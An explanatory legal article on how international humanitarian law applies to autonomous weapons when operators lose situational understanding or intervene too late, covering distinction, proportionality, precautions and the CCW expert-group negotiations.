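# Autonomous weapons and violations of international humanitarian law when operators lose situational understanding or intervene too late

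## What does international humanitarian law require of people who use autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets on its own. International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties may fight an armed conflict and protects people who are not fighting or have stopped fighting. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles and artillery. Applying it to autonomous weapons is difficult because its rules call for a person to judge a particular attack, while the person who activates the weapon leaves part of the choice of target to sensors and software.

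Suppose a commander orders an attack on enemy troop carriers along ten kilometres of road. An operator, the person who activates and supervises the weapon, launches a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors detect something to strike. It will search for an hour. At first, only military traffic is using the road. Half an hour later, families leaving a nearby town drive onto it in trucks about the same size and shape as the carriers. The sensors register a match and the munition dives.

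The operator may not have understood that the traffic had changed, because the video had frozen, there were four other munitions to watch, or the trucks looked like the convoy described in the intelligence report. In that case the operator lost situational understanding, which is knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next (researchers who study how people work with machines call it situation awareness). Or the operator may have identified the trucks correctly and sent the abort command, but the dive took six seconds and the command took eight. In that case the intervention, meaning the human act that stops, suspends or redirects an attack after activation, came too late. The two failures often occur together, since a person who understands late will also act late. They still need different remedies, because a sharper video feed would not have helped the operator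 whose abort command was too slow.

### From target profile to strike

Before launch, someone first chooses a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as marking a target. The profile for a type of military vehicle might combine shape, infrared or radar signature, speed and direction of travel, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation that works to promote and strengthen IHL. It wants a new treaty on these weapons, and some states read the existing law less strictly than it does.

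The people planning the attack also decide where and for how long the weapon will search. After activation, the weapon can engage targets without another human decision. Its sensors measure heat, light, movement, sound or radio emissions, and its software compares the readings with the target profile. A close enough match triggers the strike.

An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence. A landmine is triggered by a pressure plate, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980 against incoming missiles, searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input during the cycle. Aurel Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, uses it as the standard example in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Sari also points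 out that "the machine selects the target" is imprecise, because the operator and the system both contribute to the selection. The operator picks a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain kind, and the system finds an instance of it.

According to the ICRC, whether a strike hits a lawful target depends on whether the target profile describes only lawful targets, the sensors read the scene accurately, the software and triggering mechanism work, and the munition hits what it was aimed at. Darkness, weather, jamming and decoys can interfere with the last three. Better sensors cannot correct a profile that also fits unlawful targets, because a truck carrying a family can match it perfectly.

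When operators activate the weapon, they know the category of target and the limits of the search, but not which object will trigger a strike, exactly when or where the strike will happen, or who will be nearby. If the weapon can strike repeatedly, they may not know the number of strikes either. The ICRC concludes that users must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. That seems manageable for a gun that fires only at objects approaching a warship at the speed of a missile. It is much harder for a weapon that searches over a public road for an hour, which is why the ICRC wants tight limits on the types of target, the area and the duration.

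### What remains for the human to do

Weapons with similar sensors can leave people with very different roles. In one arrangement, the software flags a possible target and the weapon fires only if the operator approves. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop". The US Department of Defense, whose definitions Sari sets out, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention. The draft that states were negotiating in June 2026 made much the same distinction.

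A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can cancel (a human "on the loop") still counts as autonomous. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have such a supervisor, though mines are a very large exception. The person who lays a mine has no role after activation and may be hundreds of kilometres away when it explodes. A loitering munition without a data link would put its operator in the same position.

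These categories are less distinct in practice than in definition. A person who approves each strike in two seconds, looking only at the software's recommendation, contributes little judgement. If the supervisor has lost track of the scene, or the abort command cannot arrive in time, a supervised weapon is for practical purposes unsupervised. This is what happened on the road, although the munition formally had a human on the loop throughout.

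Militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians were absent or kept out by barriers. Many of these weapons are fixed in place. Most of what armed forces have learned about supervising them therefore comes from settings where a lapse is least likely to kill civilians. The ICRC sees these limits loosening, with more types of target, more offensive use, swarms, and more artificial intelligence in targeting.

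Remotely piloted drones are distinct from autonomous weapons, though news coverage often conflates the two. With the American MQ-9 Reaper, a crew on the ground chooses the target and releases the weapon. An autopilot does not make such an aircraft an autonomous weapon. Under the ICRC's definition, neither does software that locks on to a tank the pilot has already chosen and steers the drone through its last few seconds of flight.

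Decision-support systems are also software, but they do not apply force. For example, a program might search surveillance imagery and recommend vehicles to attack, leaving an officer at headquarters to decide whether to order a strike. Sari concludes that the rules on weapons govern an autonomous weapon because it is itself a weapon, whereas a decision-support system only informs someone's decision to use a weapon. An officer can still accept a bad recommendation as readily as the operator of an autonomous weapon can trust a bad target match.

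### The rules on attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under Article 49, any violent act against the enemy is an attack, even if it is defensive, so the term covers strikes by autonomous weapons.

The most basic rule is distinction. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in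 the circumstances ruling at the time".

Those last words cause much of the difficulty with autonomous weapons. A tank will nearly always meet the test. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front, which contributes to military action only while it is doing that. Once it goes back to carrying furniture, it is a civilian object again, though its shape and heat signature are the same. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that a person is a civilian (Article 50) and that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use (Article 52(3)). With an autonomous weapon, someone has to choose settings beforehand to account for that doubt, such as how close a match must be before the weapon fires.

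An attacker can also break the rule of distinction without aiming at civilians. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with weapons whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or does not know what else might trigger it. On this view, failing to understand the situation when activating the weapon can be enough for a violation, however attentive the operator is afterwards.

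The proportionality rule, in Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol, forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Some civilian harm can therefore be lawful, and there is no ratio or formula for deciding how much is excessive. An attack is judged by what the attacker could expect when deciding to launch it, so the harm it actually causes does not determine whether it was lawful. Expected harm and military advantage both depend on time and place. For example, striking a troop carrier beside a crowded bus would be expected to harm more civilians than striking it on an empty road. An operator who cannot tell which of these strikes the weapon will make has no single attack to weigh.

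The ICRC holds that every possible strike must pass the proportionality test. Several states prefer to measure the military advantage of an attack as a whole, which makes individual strikes easier to justify. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes are part of the same attack, as when loitering weapons are used against radars in an assault on an air-defence system, but not when unrelated strikes merely result from a single activation.

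Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, though lawyers disagree about whether this duty can be completed before the weapon is activated. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack that they should expect to be disproportionate. They must warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. "Feasible" means practically possible in all the circumstances, both military and humanitarian.

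Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol covers attacks already under way. Attackers must call off or pause an attack "if it becomes apparent" that they would hit something non-military or specially protected, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Losing situational understanding and intervening too late bear more directly on this duty than on any other, because it presupposes a person who can recognise these facts and still act on them. Read literally, the rule might even seem to favour inattentive operators, because facts they do not notice would not trigger the duty.

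On the ICRC's reading, the other precautions close much of that gap. Commanders must keep their information up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own. An attacker cannot use an autonomous weapon's speed to excuse a skipped precaution. If the weapon engages too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the attacker to use another feasible weapon that would reduce civilian harm by leaving time for a human check. The ICRC also demands that autonomous weapons be designed so that users can monitor them and deactivate them in time, and that any weapon that does not allow this have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a backup that switches it off.

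Soldiers are also protected once they are out of the fight. Article 41 of the Protocol prohibits attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unable to resist because of wounds or sickness. This protection applies only if the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. It covers people whom the attacker recognises as *hors de combat* and those who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such, so an attacker who failed to notice does not automatically have a defence.

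The rule against attacking people who are surrendering may be the hardest to reconcile with a target profile. The ICRC observes that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one can look alike in sensor data, and that a person's status can change within seconds. States also disagree about whether a white flag signals surrender or only a wish to talk. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations, and it wants a treaty to ban that use. Restricting the weapons to targeting vehicles would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the crew of a burning troop carrier may be climbing out with their hands up.

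### Whom the rules bind

All these duties fall on people and on the states and armed groups they fight for, not on the weapon. Software can carry out technical tasks such as comparing a shape with a profile, but a human always decides to launch, and the ICRC holds that humans must determine whether the attack is lawful and remain accountable for that determination. When lawyers ask whether an autonomous weapon "complies with IHL", the more useful question is whether a commander or operator can comply while using it.

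Several major military states have never joined Additional Protocol I, which had 175 parties by June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Customary law binds them instead. It arises from the general practice of states when they follow that practice as a legal obligation. The ILA American Branch (2016), the United States branch of the International Law Association, concluded that all states widely apply the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities as customary law, though experts still debate the scope of some definitions. The rules above overlap closely with customary law, and the ICRC matches distinction, proportionality, each of the precautions and the protection of people *hors de combat* with numbered rules in its study of customary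 law.

The details are less settled. When the ICRC discusses doubt about whether a person or object is civilian, it attributes the presumption of civilian status specifically to the Protocol. Otherwise, it refers to assessing whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack. A state outside the treaty could argue that it is required only to make that assessment. In a statement on the Protocols as a group, the ICRC complained that states that have not joined them create doubt about what the common rules are, and noted that several of those states are now at war.

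Some states outside the Protocol discuss autonomous weapons with its parties under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose five protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. In 2016 the CCW's parties agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which has met since 2017. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* (2026), written by a former member of the US delegation, reports that 80 to 100 governments usually attend, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. It has produced 11 non-binding guiding principles and works from the premise that existing IHL applies in full to autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the CCW's Seventh Review Conference gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international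 instrument. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference postponed deciding whether that instrument will be binding.

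## Why does the Convention centre on unlawful attacks?

As its full title indicates, the CCW deals with conventional weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study, describes it as a framework treaty that applies two general rules of IHL to particular weapons. These rules prohibit indiscriminate attacks and weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The protocols apply them to fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war.

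Autonomous weapons fit this scheme a little awkwardly. A blinding laser is objectionable because of the injury it causes, whoever fires it. An autonomous weapon may carry an ordinary warhead that wounds people as an artillery shell does, so the rule on unnecessary suffering has little bearing on it. That leaves the rule on indiscriminate attacks, so talks about autonomy under this treaty were always likely to centre on whether the user still knows what the weapon will hit.

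The debate over autonomous weapons began outside the CCW. Blanchard and Goussac trace it to 2010, when Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned the General Assembly about "lethal robotic technology". In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, raised the issue at the Human Rights Council in 2013 and asked for national moratoriums and an expert panel including ethicists and philosophers. Brazil and France then suggested the CCW, and its parties agreed that year to hold a meeting of experts.

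The meeting's mandate limited it to questions "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention", as quoted in *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Digital Watch's running summary of the talks. Later mandates for the group have used similar words. The debate therefore centres on unlawful attacks partly because states moved it from the Human Rights Council into a treaty about unlawful means of attack. If it had stayed in the Council, the leading example might have been police using armed robots on a crowd.

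### What states could agree on by consensus

The GGE works by consensus, so its reports contain only what no participating state is prepared to block. States have never been close to agreeing on whether to write new law. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), from the UN GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, the CCW's term), lists proposals ranging from legally binding instruments to no further legal measures. States at both ends of that range accept that existing IHL applies.

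Supporters and opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons both accept that IHL binds the people who use them, but for opposite reasons. Supporters argue that the weapons make IHL hard to obey, so states need rules that keep obedience possible. Opponents argue that a treaty would add nothing because IHL applies in full and already forbids every unlawful use. Russia has held to the opponents' view. According to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that IHL applies fully to weapons using artificial intelligence and that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans.

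Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States took a middle position in draft articles they submitted to the UN GGE on LAWS (2023). The articles contain prohibitions, such as a ban on designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, and other measures, but the six governments presented them as ways of implementing existing IHL.

Most states that made submissions to the UN Secretary-General want to go further. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) reports a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in which 47 of 58 submissions from states and groups of states supported some form of prohibition or regulation. The coalition listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opposed to a treaty or undecided. These include several of the states with the most advanced armed forces,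 and under the consensus rule any one of them can block a text that the supporters would sign. The Convention centres on unlawful attacks because none of these states can easily reject a concern framed as compliance with IHL.

### How the human role entered the talks, 2013 to 2023

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the CCW discussions in 2013, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The first expert meeting, held in 2014, was informal and lasted four days, as Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021) recounts. After two more such meetings, the parties set up the GGE. In 2017, the GGE concluded that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that the human element in the use of lethal force needed further consideration.

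The UN GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) identifies six "touch points" where people are involved in a weapon's life: political direction before development, research and development, testing and certification, deployment (with training and command), "use and abort", and assessment after use. The list let delegations discuss human control without assuming that control meant one person pressing one button. For the munition over the road, testers might have found that the target profile also fitted civilian trucks, and trainers might have taught the operator how quickly traffic can change. The operator's slow abort command belongs under "use and abort".

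States committed themselves to very little on that last point. They agreed that humans must keep responsibility for the use of force, and that this responsibility "could extend to intervention" while a weapon is operating, where that was feasible and IHL compliance required it. They also affirmed ten possible guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Others call for legal reviews of new weapons and for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment.

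In 2019 the chair drew on the opening paragraph of the principles to make the challenges that these weapons might pose to IHL a separate agenda item, according to the chair's summary for the UN GGE on LAWS (2019). That year's session added an eleventh principle, which was the only addition to the 2018 list according to the campaign group Article 36 (2019). In Digital Watch's paraphrase, the principle is that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with international law, and with IHL in particular.

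The word "interaction" was a compromise. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the negotiations, recorded that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to every reference to human control, and specifically to putting it in the new principle. The group still concluded that human judgement is essential to lawful use. Judgement may have been easier to accept because a commander can exercise all of it before launch, whereas control suggests some influence over the weapon afterwards. The parties endorsed the 11 principles that November.

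The group then adopted no substantive report in 2020 or 2021. The chair's summary of the 2020 session proposed that states ensure an operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, and described a weapon as unlawful to use if the user cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. Digital Watch lists both points among possible elements for consensus. The 2022 report has four paragraphs of conclusions, which come closest to addressing the human role in a reminder that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL.

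The 2023 session came much closer to addressing operators' loss of situational understanding and late intervention, but did not go as far in the end as its May draft had proposed. That draft of the UN GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) would have required states to refrain from using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attacks cannot be anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires. Human-machine interaction would have had to be consistent with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and those responsible for using a weapon would have had to be able, where feasible, to "interrupt, disable or otherwise control" it. The draft also called for systems predictable and understandable enough for lawful use, and for measures against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

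The report adopted by states contains none of those passages. In the official French version, *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), the UN GGE on LAWS concluded that control over these weapons is necessary to comply with IHL, including distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. The group did not specify *human* control in that sentence, or explain what control consists of. The report recalls the 2019 principles but has no wording of its own on human-machine interaction. According to the report, states should, "where necessary", limit the weapon's types of target, duration and geographical reach, and train its operators.

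States also narrowed the prohibition, agreeing not to use autonomous weapons "if they are incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) quotes this English wording and calls it circular. At Russia's insistence, the group excluded observers and civil society from the room on Friday, and it finished in the early hours of Saturday 20 May. The ICRC reported that most delegations had supported requiring systems to be predictable and understandable, so the absence of that requirement reflects what the holdouts would accept rather than what most governments thought. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* says the phrase "where necessary" lets each state decide whether it needs any limits at all.

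The criticism is mostly fair, though the word "control" had some value because four major military powers had resisted "human control" in 2019. When the parties met that November, they took note of the report and asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument. The UN's *Final report* (2023) records that they could not agree on the rules of procedure for their own meeting. By December 2025, the group's working draft, the UN GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), had restored the word "human", calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

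### The argument, one premise at a time

The case for putting operators at the centre of the talks depends on four claims. Delegations have argued about each of them, though no GGE report sets them out this way.

1. IHL requires judgements that depend on the circumstances of the attack.
2. People have to make those judgements.
3. People can make them only if they understand the situation and can still act on that understanding.
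4. Autonomy can take away the understanding, the ability to act, or both.

If all four are true, armed forces can carry out an unlawful attack with a weapon that works exactly as its designers intended. The 2023 prohibition does not address this possibility, because it covers only weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully.

The least disputed claim is that IHL requires judgements about circumstances. By adopting the 2023 report, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States accepted that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern these weapons. All three rules depend on facts at the time and place of attack. Their content remains unsettled. The organisers of an Oxford panel at the 2023 session, whose programme UNODA published, said it was common ground that IHL applies, but that how it applies is a complex question. They noted, for example, that states and lawyers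 disagree about what an attacker must know or intend for an attack to violate the ban on making civilians the object of attack.

States also agree, in general terms, that people must make the judgements. But the agreed language mostly concerns responsibility, and a person can be responsible for a strike that nobody judged individually, as when someone orders a minefield laid. Supporters of meaningful human control want more than this. In November 2023 they included a group of 36 states, the African Group, Norway and the Philippines, according to another issue of Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and China told the same meeting that humans must always control autonomous weapons. The states that resisted the phrase in 2019 have moved some way towards it. In September 2026, the UN transcript shows, the United States praised the group's new explanation of why compliance requires control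 and human judgement, and Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance. Russia added that each state should decide what form the control takes, so a state could set the limits at headquarters and consider that sufficient.

There is less agreement on the claim about understanding and acting. In a working paper for the GGE, the ICRC (2019) wrote that an operator supervising an autonomous system needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a communication link. A text from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) applies the same thinking to activation, requiring "adequate situational awareness of the operational environment", especially of risks to civilians. It treats further control during operation as possibly necessary. However, parliamentarians wrote that text, and it does not bind their governments.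 Up to 2023, the GGE's consensus on intervention went no further than the tentative sentence of 2018.

Some of that hesitation is justified. Users can also exercise control beforehand by limiting the target, area and duration, and a ship's crew may not need to stop an anti-missile gun mid-engagement to keep the attack lawful. The claim is therefore too strong if it means that every lawful use requires the ability to abort an attack under way. A narrower version is still defensible. Users must understand the situation well enough at activation to foresee the strikes the weapon could make, and the longer or wider the search, the more they need a way to intervene when that forecast goes out of date.

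Whether autonomy deprives operators of understanding or the chance to act is a factual question that diplomats cannot settle by consensus. In 2018 delegations listed harm to civilians and combatants in breach of IHL among the risks they had raised, while recording "a diversity of views". The 2023 draft's reference to automation bias would have acknowledged one way operators lose situational understanding. Experiments with people supervising automated systems are better evidence on this question than delegations' statements in Geneva.

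### What the focus on IHL leaves out

Some of the most serious objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on unlawful attacks. The ethical objection is that a machine should not trigger the killing of a person, however accurately it identifies the target, so neither better sensors nor a more attentive operator would answer it. The ICRC (2021) cites its earlier conclusion that loss of human agency, diffusion of moral responsibility and loss of human dignity could together rule out autonomous weapons directed at people. Klare and Liang report that in 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed".

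Human rights specialists worry about situations where IHL does not apply. The CCW covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but not ordinary policing. Blanchard and Goussac report that Morris Tidball-Binz, who now holds the mandate that Alston and Heyns once held, recommended in 2024 that states refrain from using autonomous weapons domestically. A treaty based only on distinction and proportionality in attack would not cover a border force that used the weapons in peacetime.

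Autonomous weapons also pose a danger to peace. In its December 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN General Assembly expressed concern about an arms race, miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of these weapons to non-state groups. At the 2023 GGE session, the European Union, the Philippines and a Cambridge research centre held a side event on how one system's false alarm might set off others. Blanchard and Goussac note that most states regard such security questions as outside the group's remit, and that Pakistan proposed taking them to the Conference on Disarmament instead. The GGE does address proliferation in one of its guiding principles, under which states developing new weapons should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire them.

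The concern about unlawful attacks and the ethical objection to autonomous weapons are distinct, and neither fully covers the other. If engineers built an autonomous weapon whose users never broke IHL, the dignity objection would remain. Escalation might become more likely, since governments would have fewer reasons to hold the weapon back, and police forces could still buy it. If states instead banned all autonomous weapons aimed at people but allowed those aimed at vehicles, that would answer much of the ethical objection, but the families on the road would still die in their trucks.

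The focus on IHL is defensible for the CCW because it gives negotiators a standard that the major military states already accept, and because it leads to measures that armed forces can carry out, such as time limits and abort links. It is less defensible as a judgement about which dangers are greatest, since nobody in these talks has shown that unlawful strikes would kill more people than a war that autonomous weapons helped to start. States that want a treaty seem to understand this. According to Blanchard and Goussac's interviews, they have deliberately kept the General Assembly discussions complementary to the CCW, to keep a small group of mostly Western states on board while raising the wider concerns in New York.

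### Could autonomy make attacks more lawful?

Some governments argue that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with IHL. At the GGE's March 2019 session, delegates said this was because the weapons could sometimes perform better than humans, according to Ethics and Technology's *Resume CCW GGE LAWS 2019 I* (2019), an observer's summary. In September 2026 Russia told the UN preparatory meeting that it already saw major advantages in these weapons for reducing harmful effects in the context of IHL. This view also has some support in agreed texts. Under one guiding principle, states should consider using the technology to uphold compliance, and the UN General Assembly accepted in 2025 that new technologies could help to protect civilians better "in certain circumstances".

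An autonomous weapon could well do better than a soldier who makes a bad decision. Soldiers shoot out of fear, exhaustion and revenge, none of which affects a munition. An uncrewed weapon can also wait for a clearer sensor reading when a frightened crew might fire first.

But a commander has to judge the attack at hand, and a good average across many attacks does not show that this one is lawful. The ICRC therefore wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, including those that learn new targets during use. A system might make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still make them in places nobody could have foreseen. Accuracy also cannot make up for a target profile that does not suit the situation, as with the trucks on the road.

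Much of the promised benefit does not require removing the human either. Better sensors can show an operator that the traffic has changed, and a self-destruct mechanism can end a search that has gone on too long. To show that autonomy itself improves compliance, a government would need to compare an autonomous weapon with a person using the same sensors and munition, in conditions where civilians come and go. Russia offered no such comparison in its September statement, but it did say that human control helps to ensure compliance. Its remaining disagreement with the treaty's supporters is about who decides what that control must include.

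## When must the attacker know that the target is lawful?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions an attacker must take, but it sets no single moment by which the attacker must know that the target is lawful. With a rifle this hardly matters, because the soldier looks, decides and fires within seconds. An autonomous weapon can strike an hour after the decision to use it, and by then the facts that made the target lawful may have changed. Governments that agree on the need for human judgement can therefore disagree about when a person must exercise it.

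The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while and that an autonomous weapon strikes after it has returned to purely civilian use. Suppose the soldiers board at 9.00 and a commander activates the weapon at 9.10, with a target profile that fits the bus. The soldiers get off at 9.30, civilian passengers get on at 9.40, and the weapon strikes at 9.50. The bus is a military objective at activation because soldiers are using it, but it is a civilian object full of civilians when the weapon strikes. Its shape, heat and speed might be the same throughout.

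An incoming missile at sea is a much easier case. A missile is a military objective by nature, and it remains one until it explodes or falls into the water. A crew that switches the ship's gun to automatic doesn't know which missile the gun will hit, but it does know that any missile flying at the ship will be a lawful target whenever it arrives. The main remaining danger is that the gun will fire at something that isn't a missile.

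### Verifying the target

Sari argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object the weapon will hit. An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The appeals chamber reasoned similarly in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević. The defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, but the chamber insisted on a case-by-case assessment.

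Sari divides verification into four parts. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective, and confirms that the object about to be struck is the one the information concerns. Sari calls the last part individuation. In the case of the bus, a drone might film the soldiers boarding, an analyst might check the time of the film against a second source, and a legal adviser might then conclude that the bus is a military objective while it carries them. Individuation would still require someone or something to recognise the same bus on the road.

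The commander could have had the film, the check and the legal conclusion by 9.10. That conclusion no longer held after 9.30, when the soldiers got off the bus. From then on, correctly recognising the bus would only have made the weapon more likely to hit a target that was no longer lawful.

States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol calls for attackers to seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. According to Sari's survey of national practice, Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United Kingdom gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation.

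Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object to treating certainty as a fixed threshold because armed forces do not choose targets that way. Sari agrees, and argues that the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the risk posed by misidentification. A person looking at one target can sensibly apply this standard, but it is difficult to apply to an autonomous weapon if a single confidence setting, chosen in advance, has to cover both an empty road and a crowded one.

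Attackers must check a target again if time passes between the first check and the attack. The British manual requires commanders to keep reviewing their target lists, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) likewise holds that attackers must update their information if there is a gap between planning and attack. The commander at 9.10 therefore needed to know how long the soldiers would stay on the bus or have a way of looking again, while the ship's crew needed neither.

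### Minimising civilian harm

To choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, planners need to know when and where civilians are likely to be, and what each available weapon would do there. Quéguiner gives examples from ordinary bombing. In Iraq in 2003, American forces tried to bomb urban areas at night, when people had left the streets. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to approach city bridges at an angle that would send stray bombs into the river instead of onto housing.

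An attacker can do much of this before activating an autonomous weapon, because it depends more on patterns of civilian life than on the identity of one target. The commander could have looked up when the bus normally ran, limited the search to ten minutes, or left buses out of the target profile. Sari correctly objects that nobody can do all of it in advance, because the expected harm depends on which target the weapon selects. But a planner who knows that the bus service resumes at 9.40 can foresee the risk to buses without knowing which one the weapon will find.

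Quéguiner adds that states need not buy the most precise weapons on the market, but must use the precise weapons they already have when practically possible. By the same reasoning, an army that owns munitions with an abort link would need a reason to send one without an abort link over a public road.

The Protocol is less detailed about operations at sea or in the air, for which Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions", though Quéguiner notes that customary law certainly adds more. As precautions, the crew facing a missile might check for nearby ships and aircraft and restrict the directions in which the gun can fire.

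### Refraining from a disproportionate attack

To judge proportionality, a person must know what the attack would gain and which civilians it could be expected to harm. The ICRC counts reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, which matters most when an attack damages infrastructure that civilians depend on.

Proportionality no longer applied to the strike on the bus at 9.50, because the rule weighs incidental harm against the advantage of hitting a military objective, and there was no military objective left. The strike would have been an attack on a civilian object even if only the driver had been aboard. Proportionality would matter if the soldiers had stayed on the bus and it had stopped outside a school. The target would then still be lawful, but the expected harm would be far greater than the commander had anticipated when activating the weapon.

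The Protocol requires planners to refrain from "deciding to launch" an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm. A person can make this forecast when activating the weapon, provided it covers every place the weapon might strike. Sari argues, however, that the rule applies only after activation, because the weapon has not selected a specific target before then. The words "deciding to launch" seem to refer to an earlier judgement, but this depends on when the attack begins, which is disputed. Sari's practical point holds either way, because a commander who does not know whether the bus will be in open country or outside a school cannot assess the two situations as one attack.

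Experience with human crews suggests that haste makes judgements about civilian harm worse. Quéguiner, drawing on Human Rights Watch's account of the 2003 war in Iraq, reports that assessments of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets. They did not work well for targets that appeared suddenly, because there was too little time for a precise estimate, and the bombing of these targets was often disproportionate. People supervising autonomous weapons may have the same difficulty, since nearly every target appears suddenly to them.

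### Cancelling or suspending the attack

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack exists because earlier judgements may turn out to be wrong, so nobody can fulfil it when activating the weapon. To fulfil it, someone has to learn before impact that the strike would be unlawful.

Quéguiner gives two examples from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. In one, on 14 April, NATO planners had already ordered several attacks on a convoy they believed was military when they began to doubt that it was, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, more stable aircraft to look. When its crew reported both military and civilian vehicles, the planners called off further attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause but notes that the planners could still be liable for not having had these doubts before the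 first attacks.

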